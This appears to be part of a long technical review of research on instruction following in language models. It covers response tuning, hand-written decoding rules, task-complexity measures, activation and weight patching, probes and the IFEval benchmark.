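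Their own explanation is that the base model already gives the right response a higher probability than other responses, but gives all of them a lower probability than text that isn't a response. For example, suppose a base model is given "What is the capital of France?" and has only three possible continuations, with invented probabilities. Another quiz question has 0.989, "Paris." has 0.010, and a recipe for tiramisu, which would be a good response to some other request, has 0.001. Suppose response tuning then makes anything that looks like a response 1,000 times more likely relative to everything else. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, "Paris." has 0.83, and the recipe and the quiz question have about 0.08 each. The tuning never paired the question with its answer. "Paris." was already ten times as likely as the recipe, and the tuning kept that ratio while making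 the quiz question much less likely, so "Paris." became the most likely continuation.

To test whether real base models have such preferences, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of examples from the Alpaca data and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response belongs to a randomly chosen instruction. Guessing would get this right half the time. The base Llama-2-7B got it right 80.4% of the time, and the version tuned on LIMA 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So tuning did not improve this ability at all.

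The test is easy, though, because a response to a random other instruction is usually about a different subject. A model can pass by associating mascarpone with tiramisu, for example. It would need finer distinctions to assign a higher probability to a three-sentence summary of an article than to a four-sentence one when the instruction specifies three sentences. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which tend to be higher for short responses, and this may account for some of the failures. The test shows only that base models connect requests with responses on the right subject.

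### Tuning on one narrow task

Response tuning still trained the model on a wide range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues next tuned models on responses that would be bad answers to nearly any other request. They used 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title, 374 short Python programs, and 1,000 examples each of worked maths problems, recipes and chess games. For chess, the input was the two players' ratings and the output was the list of moves. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against a model tuned on LIMA in the usual way.

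| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model answered in prose. Some traces of the tuning data remained, however. The recipe model opened its answer with a hyphen, as though starting a list of ingredients, and the maths model often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training examples marked the final answer. The maths model used its training style when a request closely resembled a maths problem, and otherwise wrote ordinary responses.

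The model tuned on chess games was the exception, since almost everything it wrote was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because nearly all games start with one of a few moves, so the model learned to begin that way whatever the input. If so, tuning can override the base model's tendency to respond to a request when the first few tokens of the training examples are consistent enough.

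These models often gave poor answers, and one said that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia". Still, neither their tuning data nor the typical behaviour of a base model would suggest that they would follow instructions. A developer who tunes a model for one purpose therefore can't count on it to do only that, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing such a model as carefully as a general chatbot.

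### Three rules written by hand

If such different kinds of training all lead to instruction following, the change they make might be simple. To find out how simple, Hewitt and colleagues did no training at all. They wrote a program of about 20 lines that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and used the scores to adjust the probabilities of the base Llama-2-7B at each step. With w for a possible next token and x for the text so far, the combined model is

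p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, which makes the results add up to one. The rules' own probability for a token is proportional to exp(r), where r is the token's total score. In practice, then, the program multiplies each base probability by exp(r) and rescales. A score of 0 means no change relative to other unscored tokens, and a score of −4 divides a token's weight by about 55.

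The scores come from three rules:

- The token that ends the response gets a score of 15 × (length so far) / 250, which rises as the response grows.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. For instance, the opening angle bracket, which is part of the chat template, gets −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while bullet points, new lines and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Any token that the response has already used gets −1.5.

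The next table shows how the first token is chosen after "What is the capital of France?" The base probabilities are invented, but the scores are the ones Hewitt and colleagues used. In this example, the base model is most likely to repeat the template by opening another message, and next most likely to start either "I don't know" or "The capital is Paris".

| Next token | Base probability | Score | exp(score) | Product | Final probability |
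|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening angle bracket | 0.50 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| I | 0.20 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| The | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| all others together | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of "The" rises from 0.20 to 0.64, although no rule favours it, because the rules suppress the alternatives. The end marker's score is zero at this point but reaches 6 after 100 tokens, which multiplies its weight by about 400. If the base model gave it a probability of 0.001 there and the rules left the other tokens alone, its probability would rise to about 0.29. None of the responses reached 250 tokens.

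With the three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, slightly more than it won after tuning on maths or poems. Removing any one of them lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule for ending the response, 14.3% without the penalty on repeated words and 16.3% without the fixed scores. Hewitt explains that base models otherwise write for too long, repeat the formatting of the prompt, or write one reasonable sentence followed by variations on it.

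The rules are the same whatever the user asks, so anything in the output that depends on the request must come from the base model. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that pretraining supplies at least a basic ability to respond to instructions. But the ability is no more than basic. Hewitt and colleagues show three responses that they did not select for quality, and say that only one is good, an explanation of how to play kickball. When asked how the states got their names, the model described the United States in general and didn't answer the question. The experiment shows only that a simple change can be enough to make a base model respond to instructions, and Hewitt doubts that models learn anything like these rules when developers tune them.

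### What a win rate measures

These win rates measure how helpful a response looks to a judge, so they measure output control only loosely. A 120-word response to a request for at most 100 words can still win if it reads better than the alternative. LIMA's evaluation has the same limitation. Its test prompts averaged about 30 tokens, which left little room for detailed requirements, and Zhou and colleagues judged for themselves whether a response met the requirements.

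Judges can also be badly wrong about tasks with a correct answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the original LIMA study, rated the LIMA copy's response better in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths copy's in 0.24%. The judge evidently rewarded a chatty style over a correct answer. On questions that required combining two facts, however, it chose the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

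Response tuning would be an unusually clean test of whether the ability to follow exact constraints comes from pretraining. Ordinary instruction tuning can itself teach a model to use the number in "summarise this in three sentences". Response tuning leaves out the instruction, so if the tuned model still kept to three sentences when asked, it must have got that ability from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Their 43.3% is therefore good evidence that base models can tell roughly what a user wants, but not evidence for or against their ability to count sentences or avoid a banned word on request.

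### The hypothesis as a claim about short programs

Part of the trouble with the superficial alignment hypothesis is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no exact meanings. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity from the theory of computation. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a way of scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

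C(T, δ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P) ≥ δ

A program that solves school maths problems with 90% accuracy would presumably be very long, since it has to process English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now let the program use the parameters θ of a language model without counting them towards its length. The shortest program that reaches the same score is then C(T, δ | θ), and the difference

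C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the amount of information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis says that many useful tasks have a high complexity on their own and a low complexity given a pretrained model.

This puts the earlier kinds of evidence on one scale. A prompt, a small set of tuning examples, and a set of changes to the parameters can each form part of a program, and each has a length in bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress any text in a program. The compressed size in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the text, which is the training loss apart from the base of the logarithm, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. They don't count standard Python libraries toward a program's length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so their figures are upper limits, the lengths of the shortest programs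 they could find.

The tests covered three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems in GSM8K. A 545-byte program, most of it the Python script, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

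#### Checkable constraints cost more

The third task, IFEval, comes closest to measuring whether pretraining supplies control over exact constraints. It adds rules such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas" to ordinary requests and checks them with code. The best programs for it were much longer, at least a little over 1.25 megabytes. In a separate comparison with Olmo3-7B, the best score on maths (67.6%) took about 0.6 megabytes and the best score on IFEval (68.5%) about 3 megabytes. Programs of 12.5 kilobytes scored far lower on both. Three megabytes is tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text in the model's pretraining, but it is thousands of times more than a short prompt. A base model's ability to obey exact rules therefore seems harder to bring out than the response-tuning results might suggest.

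Scores on IFEval also overstate that ability, because some of its rules, such as leaving out commas, are easy to satisfy by accident. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a version of Olmo3-7B with random parameters and no pretraining, the best program scored 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 1.1% on maths.

#### What post-training adds

Even a pretrained model can need a very long program to score well. SmolLM3's accuracy on maths kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After its developers post-trained it, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Its best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

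They acknowledge a simpler explanation for some of this. The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. If a model has already been trained on a task, a program doesn't need to add much.

The definition also leaves out the work of finding the program. To adapt models to IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used 37,000 examples, which they produced by having a post-trained Olmo3 model attempt each request ten times and keeping the responses that passed. The resulting program may be short, but that doesn't mean someone could have written it without this search, or that it took little training. It is also hard to call SmolLM3's own post-training data a small set of examples. It contained 37.5 billion unique tokens, about 50,000 times as many as LIMA, though still under half a percent of what the model's developers used in the first stage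 of pretraining.

### Gains that continue with more examples

If tuning only teaches a format, its benefits should run out quickly. Raghavendra and colleagues found that they don't. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples for each of several tasks, and the scores followed a power law,

score = a × D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and a and b depend on the model and task. For Llama-3-8B on maths, b was 7.66, so ten times as many examples raised the score by about 35%. The gains were smaller on IFEval and depended on the data. Ten times as many examples from Conifer, a dataset of requests with many explicit constraints, raised the score by about 21%, compared with 12% for Dolly, whose requests contain few. On the fitted curve for Conifer, the model goes from about 46% at 100 examples to 64% at 5,000. So models continue to get better at obeying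 explicit constraints well after a hundred examples, especially if the examples contain constraints.

Style did saturate early. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to decline. They argue that the remaining improvement came from better reasoning, and point out that total mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. For maths, the correlations (r²) were 0.98 and 0.93, but this is weak evidence because the difference is small and comes from four versions of one model.

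They also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of questions that required a further step of reasoning, such as naming the father of the singer in the story. A version first tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71%. The tuning improved the model's ability to use information about the events without teaching it anything about them.

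According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert takes a similar view to Raghavendra and colleagues. He argues that if the ability were already in the model, performance should level off after a little tuning, but on many tasks it takes a lot. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount needed depends on the target score. Under their definition, the same task can need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 90%, so performance can rise quickly at first and then improve slowly for a long time. Their longer programs couldn't get Olmo3-32B much above 78.4% on maths, and they suspect that further gains would need considerably more information.

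This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but weaker. The original hypothesis was that tuning teaches a choice of format, while the new version is only that a short program can get a good score, whatever the program does. Rising scores also don't show where the ability came from. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves write that models improve their reasoning in post-training "or learn to apply it effectively", and the second possibility is close to the hypothesis.

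### Separating style from the rest

Chen and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of tuning is superficial. The last step in a language model is a linear layer, a matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. They trained only this matrix in the base Llama-2, keeping the rest of the model fixed, to match the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible. This training can change which tokens the model picks in a given state, but not the processing that leads to that state. They call whatever the model gains this way superficial knowledge.

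The adjusted models produced no more toxic or harmful responses than the chat models, so by this measure the change in safety behaviour was entirely superficial. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, the adjustment also recovered 78% of the chat models' gain on questions that test for common misconceptions, and 58% of their gain on maths. The adjustment raised the 7-billion model's maths score from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response. The adjustment removed nearly all of the difference in those tokens, but less of it in later ones.

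One published example shows how a change of style can improve accuracy. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the three prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens. The adjusted model began "To find the total cost" and worked out each product correctly, but failed to add $204, $160 and $330 correctly, getting $894. The chat model wrote out similar steps and got the right sum, $694. Starting with "To find" was a matter of style, but it led the adjusted model to write out steps that it could already carry out one at a time.

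Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves reasoning and the use of context. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason why only changes to the output layer should count as superficial. They also found that training this layer alone gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods. If their objection is right, the missing 42% of the gain on maths could come from an ability that the base model already has but that changing the output layer can't bring out. To tell whether the ability is new, one would have to know what tuning changes in the earlier layers.

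### Instruction data in the pretraining text

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining already included questions and answers. The same could also be true of the base models in these experiments. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule it out for Llama-2, so they repeated their main experiments with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data, and got much the same results.

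The word "intentionally" matters because 60% of LIMA's examples came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, public websites of the kind that developers collect for pretraining. A model trained on such pages practises continuing a question with its answer before any tuning, and the response-ranking results are what one would expect from that practice. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which concerns when a model acquires an ability, not which pages it learns from. But if the ability comes from examples on the web, it is probably strongest for the kinds of request that people often answer there. The web has many answered how-to questions, for example, but few pages where someone asks for an explanation without commas and gets one.

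## The view that models form and use a representation of the instruction

Base models already give a suitable response a higher probability than an unsuitable one, so something inside them must connect requests with responses. On the third view, the connection is an internal state that represents the task. This view conflicts with the pattern-matching view if the state depends on the instruction's meaning and not just its wording.

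This view makes testable predictions. The model's representation of the instruction should change when the instruction's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. If the model uses this representation, inserting it into a run that never contained the instruction should make the model do the task.

### Activation patching

Researchers test the last prediction with activation patching, copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then process each token's activation separately. The activation at the full stop that ends an instruction can therefore carry information about the instruction, but not about a query that comes after it.

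For example, the query could be "sparrow". If the instruction before it asks for the animal's most typical colour, the answer is "brown". If the instruction asks whether the animal can fly, the answer is "yes". To find out whether the end of the flying instruction carries the task, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Run the model on the flying instruction followed by "sparrow", and save the activation at the instruction's final full stop in one layer, such as layer 4.
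2. Run the model on a meaningless filler token followed by "sparrow", and note where "yes" ranks among the possible next tokens.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the filler token's activation in layer 4 with the saved one and let the model compute the rest as usual.

The last two runs differ only in the copied activation, so if "yes" ranks higher in the third run, that activation caused the rise. An activation from the colour instruction should make "brown" rank higher instead.

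One way to measure the effect is the change in reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the answer's rank. If "yes" rose from 20th place to 4th, the change would be 1/4 − 1/20 = 0.20. A rise from far down the list to first place would give a change of almost 1.

### Instruction vectors in OLMo-2

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, ran this experiment on OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They call the activations at the end of the instruction "instruction vectors". At each size they compared the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They wrote two pairs of tasks, with the same queries for both tasks in a pair. In one pair, the model gives an animal's colour or says whether it can fly. In the other, it gives an adjective's comparative or its antonym. Four more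 tasks came from BigBench, a public collection: judging an interpretation of a metaphor, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects, and choosing the sarcastic statement.

The experiment tested whether a model works out the task before it reaches the query or only while processing it. Copying the vector raised the rank of the right answer most at particular layers. Since the vector comes from a point before the query, the model must have formed some of its information about the task by then. The table shows the largest average change in reciprocal rank from copying one or two layers.

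| Model | Antonym | Comparative | Colour | Can it fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1B, after DPO | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 7B, base | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 7B, after DPO | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

These gains are modest. Even a gain of 0.17 would only move an answer from 20th place to fourth or fifth, and a few queries with large gains could account for much of the average gain. On the BigBench tasks, the two post-trained 1B models gained at most 0.01. Yet most of the models gave the right kind of answer more than half the time when they had the whole instruction. A model with the whole prompt can use the activation of every word, whereas the patched run has only one token's state. The vector seems to carry part of what the model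 uses, and on some tasks very little.

#### Two layers together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that copying two layers at once has at least as large an effect as the two separate effects added together:

effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

The base 1B model's results fit this for flying but not for colour. For flying, copying layers 4 and 8 together gave 0.17, while neither layer alone was among the ten best combinations, the weakest of which gave 0.05. For colour, layer 6 alone gave 0.11 and layer 7 alone gave 0.10, but the two together gave 0.14, less than their sum of 0.21. The published significance tests can't show how general the effect is, because they were probably set up wrongly. Each query was coded as 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, and the reported t-values are about −1,000 and below. A hundred such outcomes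 give values like these when compared with 50 instead of 0.5.

If the effect is real for some layers, a researcher who patches one layer at a time could miss the contribution of a layer that works only in combination with another.

#### Two hundred rewordings

To test whether the vectors depended on an instruction's exact wording, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a language model write 200 rewordings of each instruction and checked them by hand. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probe identified the task from the vector of an unseen rewording more than 98% of the time, for both base and post-trained models.

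The representation view predicts this result, but the test is easy. An instruction to give an antonym will usually contain "antonym" or "opposite", and one asking whether an animal can fly will usually mention flight, so a probe could do well by detecting those words. A harder test would use instructions that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, such as "say whether it can fly" and "say whether it cannot fly". Jang and colleagues found in 2022 that models made errors on negated prompts of this kind, but no two of the eight OLMo tasks form such a pair.

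### Whether tuning is needed to use the vector

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then examined what the vector does after it forms. They replaced each non-linear step in the model with a linear function that matches it near the current input. This turns the output into a sum of contributions, one for each path information can take from an input token to the answer. There are too many paths to compute, so they first followed only the token to which each attention head attends most, then repeated the analysis with the top two and three. They counted the paths that would on their own place the right answer among the top 100 tokens. They ran this analysis only on the 1B models because of memory limits.

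The last token of the instruction generally had the most such paths. In the flying task, which adds "Print 'yes' or 'no'" in a second sentence, the full stop after the first sentence had more than the last token. The instruction is already complete at that point, so this fits the idea that the model represents the task as soon as it can.

The active attention heads were nearly the same across instructions in the earliest layers but differed in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a shared process builds the vector, and that the vector then determines which later components handle the query. They add that base models also form such vectors, but that the vectors have this effect only after instruction tuning.

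The evidence for that last claim is mixed. In its favour, copying the vector raised the raw score of the right answer in the flying task by up to 5.36 in the 7B model after DPO, compared with 0.66 in the base model. But raw scores can rise for every token at once, so the researchers rely mainly on rank, and the gains in rank were no larger after tuning. The path counts involve no intervention, so they show which heads were active but not what would happen without them. In the base model that Hewitt and colleagues adjusted with three hand-written rules, the request could already determine the output. Tuning may well make the selection more reliable, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues' word "indispensable" seems too strong.

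### The layer where the keyword stops mattering

If a model turns an instruction into a state, it should no longer need the instruction's words after some point in the computation. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, looked for this point using pairs of prompts that differed in one keyword. In one task, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field. In another, it reports where two people want to go and asks who chose a given place. A third task asks for the first or last letter of a word. At each layer, they copied the keyword's activation from one prompt into the other and recorded the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer switched to that of the prompt the activation came from.

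In tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the flip rate was high in the early layers and then fell to nearly zero. The paper calls the layer where it falls the onset of instruction execution. The rate is high early on because replacing a word's activation at the start amounts to replacing the word. The fall indicates that, by the onset, the model has moved what it needs from the keyword to other positions. In the 8B model, copying the activation of the last token before the answer had almost no effect until the onset and some effect after it, though less than the keyword had at its peak.

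A control that copied activations from the facts in the prompt never changed an answer. But in the published examples, those facts come before the keyword and are the same in both prompts, so their activations are identical and copying them could not have changed the answer.

Pola and Balasubramanian also tested two-step tasks, such as finding a field's value and then giving its first letter. The onset came at about the same depth as before. They infer that the model has by then formed a policy for the task, which the later layers carry out. A simpler explanation might be that the onset marks the end of a lookup. In two of the three basic tasks, the keyword only determines which item to look up, and the operation is the same in both prompts. The keyword changes the operation only in the letter task, where it is "first" or "last".

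### Task vectors from worked examples

A prompt can also specify a task without an instruction, by giving examples such as "hot : cold, tall : short, big : ?" Bigoulaeva and colleagues credit Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) with finding that models form a compact state from such examples. Inserting this state, which Todd and colleagues call a function vector, into a run without examples makes the model perform the task.

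Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions as well as from examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads contributed only to the vectors from examples, some only to those from instructions, and some to both. Using both kinds of vector together also helped more than using either alone. So the model does not seem to form the same state for "give the opposite" regardless of how the prompt expresses it, which counts against a strong version of the representation view, in which the model has a single concept of each task. If examples can set up a task through a partly separate mechanism, that may also help to explain why Kung and Peng could remove task definitions with so little loss of performance.

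### What tuning changes inside the model

Much of the earlier work on tuning compared models' outputs. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu et al., 2024) on how base and tuned models differ in behaviour. According to Alajrami and colleagues, Ren et al. (2024) found that tuning aligns instructions with the model's existing knowledge rather than adding new knowledge. Two later studies looked at individual neurons.

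#### Instruction-specific neurons

In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 instructions in six categories: classification, code, question answering, text generation, maths and summarisation. For each instruction, they identified the neurons active on the largest share of its tokens. Two instructions from the same category tended to share more of these neurons than two from different categories, most clearly for classification, summarisation, code and maths.

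They ran the same instructions through each model before and after tuning and measured the overlap between the two sets of neurons, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was between 0.51 and 0.62 for two Llama-2 models and between 0.38 and 0.43 for a Mistral model. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means two thirds of the neurons stayed the same. The distribution of these neurons across layers also changed little, which suggests that tuning adjusts an existing process rather than building a new one.

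Zhang and colleagues describe these neurons as responsible for processing and executing instructions, but they measured only how often the neurons were active. They didn't switch any off to see whether the model stopped following instructions. Instructions about code also share vocabulary, such as "function" and "Java", so neurons that respond to those words would show the same pattern.

#### Copying weights from the tuned model

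Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did intervene, and on longer outputs. They used IFEval constraints, such as writing in capital letters or without commas, and pairs of base and tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For each constraint, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. This gave a vector for the constraint. (Adding such vectors can also steer a model's output, the subject of *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024).) Then they copied the parameters of a single neuron or attention head from the tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activation towards the vector:

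score = (similarity after copying − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

A score of 1 means that patching this one component brings the base model as close to the vector as the tuned model is. Unlike activation patching, weight patching keeps the input the same and changes the parameters. An attention head can matter in activation patching merely because it passes on a signal from other components, whereas weight patching tests whether tuning made the relevant change in the head itself.

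For the capital-letters constraint, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers of the 3B model, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the signal, middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output. This is supported by the finding that the important heads in the tuned model attended much more to the instruction's words than the matching heads in the base model did.

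The division of labour was the same across the constraints, but the components mostly differed. When Sun and colleagues restored 2,000 early neurons chosen for one constraint and tested every constraint, compliance usually recovered most on the one the neurons were chosen for. So there is no sign of a general instruction-following component that handles any rule a user might write.

These results begin to show what tuning changes in the earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues' experiment on the output layer left open. Sun and colleagues added the tuned model's vectors to the base 3B model and recovered part of the gap in compliance, most of all in the middle to late layers. So for these constraints, the base model could act on the state but apparently didn't form it strongly enough itself. This complicates Bigoulaeva and colleagues' account, in which the base model forms the state but can't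 use it to select a path. The tasks may explain the difference, since giving a one-word answer makes different demands from following a rule throughout a response, but nobody has shown this.

Sun and colleagues chose the six constraints because the rest of IFEval gave vectors too weak for the analysis. Their account may therefore hold only for constraints that a model represents unusually clearly. The neuron rankings are also less certain in larger models, where testing every neuron exactly is very slow. In the 13B model, exact testing took about 20 days of computation and an approximation took 28 seconds, but the two methods shared only 49% of their top 1,000 neurons.

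### Information that a model contains but may not use

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Activations contain a great deal of information about the input, and a classifier trained on them can pick out features that have no effect on the answer. As the title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) suggests, a probe that seems to detect how a model is reasoning may instead be detecting the format of the task.

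In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), training robot-control models on instructions made the target object readable from their activations with a probe. The researchers then tested whether the robot succeeded more often on instructions where the probe was more accurate. Across 36 instructions in 15 scenes, the association was positive but not significant. When they compared each instruction before and after training, the correlation between the change in probe accuracy and the change in success was 0.36 (p = 0.081). Fifteen scenes are too few to rule out a link, but better probe accuracy does not guarantee better control.

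Researchers also use probes to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will follow the instruction. Heo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do LLMs internally "know" when they follow instructions?*, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe as a search for a single dimension that yields instruction following. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trained probes at the end of the instruction, but to predict whether the model would succeed at the task. For GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a non-linear probe scored 0.76. Hard questions probably look different from easy ones inside a model, so such a probe could work by detecting difficulty, which would reveal little about whether the model represents what the user asked for.

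Patching gives better evidence because researchers change the state and observe the effect. But the patching experiments on complete tasks used models with at most eight billion parameters and answers about one word long. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also put the instruction before the query in their prompts, whereas real requests often mix the two.

Even perfect patching results on such tasks would show only that the model holds a label for the task, and three bits are enough to label eight tasks. A person who understood the intent behind a request to keep a funeral speech short would also know not to leave out the name of the deceased. A state that merely makes responses shorter would not determine whether the name stays in. Experiments with one right answer per query can't distinguish such a state from a representation of the intent.

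### What would count against each view

The pattern-matching view would be hard to defend if instruction vectors depended on what an instruction means rather than how it is worded. Suppose that the vector from "say whether it cannot fly" made a model answer "no" to "sparrow", and that vectors from unfamiliar paraphrases without the usual keywords did the same. A defender of the view could still say that the model only associates features of prompts with features of responses, but would have to count the meaning of the whole instruction as one of those features, which gives up most of the claim.

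The best test of the view that pretraining supplies the ability is to exchange states between the base and tuned models. If a base model could not do a task even with the tuned model's vector, and no small adaptation helped, tuning would have built something that pretraining did not supply. The partial recovery in Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this view for six constraints. For constraints with weak vectors, either result is still possible.

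The representation view is harder to refute. It would be wrong about a task if overwriting the supposed state left the output unchanged, or if that state varied with the wording rather than the task. But when a patch has almost no effect, as on several of the BigBench tasks, a defender can reply that the model spreads the task over several tokens or represents it only once it reaches the query. Both are plausible, and Pola and Balasubramanian's results show information moving between positions across layers. The view is testable only if its defenders specify in advance where the state should be and how much of the model's compliance should disappear without it.

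## Whether following survives rewording and unfamiliar constraints

A model that uses the meaning of an instruction should respond the same way when a user rewords it, and should be able to follow a rule that never appeared in its training, as long as the rule is within its abilities. A model that only matches the templates in its tuning data should struggle with both. In practice, the two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart. Tuning data contains many wordings of common requests, so a template-matching model could handle most ways of asking for a summary. A model that uses the meaning of a word limit can also still miss it. The most useful experiments therefore change only the wording, or train a model on some constraints and test it on others.

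### Early studies of wording

Sadrieh (2026) reviews the main findings from 2024 in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompts that varied only in formatting, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and ran more than 6.5 million evaluations on 20 models. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so the top model in a comparison using one prompt per task could change with a different prompt.

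Cao and colleagues found that larger models were not steadier across prompts. The standard deviation of scores rose slightly, from 0.133 for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion, although the larger model's average score was higher. The larger model's scores on its best and worst prompts were 45.48 points apart.

These figures are extremes, and testing enough wordings will turn up a bad one even if most make little difference. The Llama-2 models also date from 2023, so the results are better evidence that earlier models were sensitive to wording than of how sensitive current ones are.

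### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test of output control. Each of its 541 prompts is an ordinary request with one or more constraints that a short program can check. The constraints come from a list of 25 types, including word counts, required and forbidden words, the language of the response, a set number of bullet points, JSON format, all capitals, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas.

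If every prompt stated its constraint in the same words, a high score might only show that a model can follow that phrasing. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues had a language model reword the prompts, then checked and edited each one by hand.

They scored responses in two ways. Under strict scoring, the program checks the response as written. This can be unfair, since a model told to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if it puts the sentence in bold. Under loose scoring, the program also checks versions of the response with the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. This can wrongly accept a response that is over its word limit, because deleting a line may bring it under.

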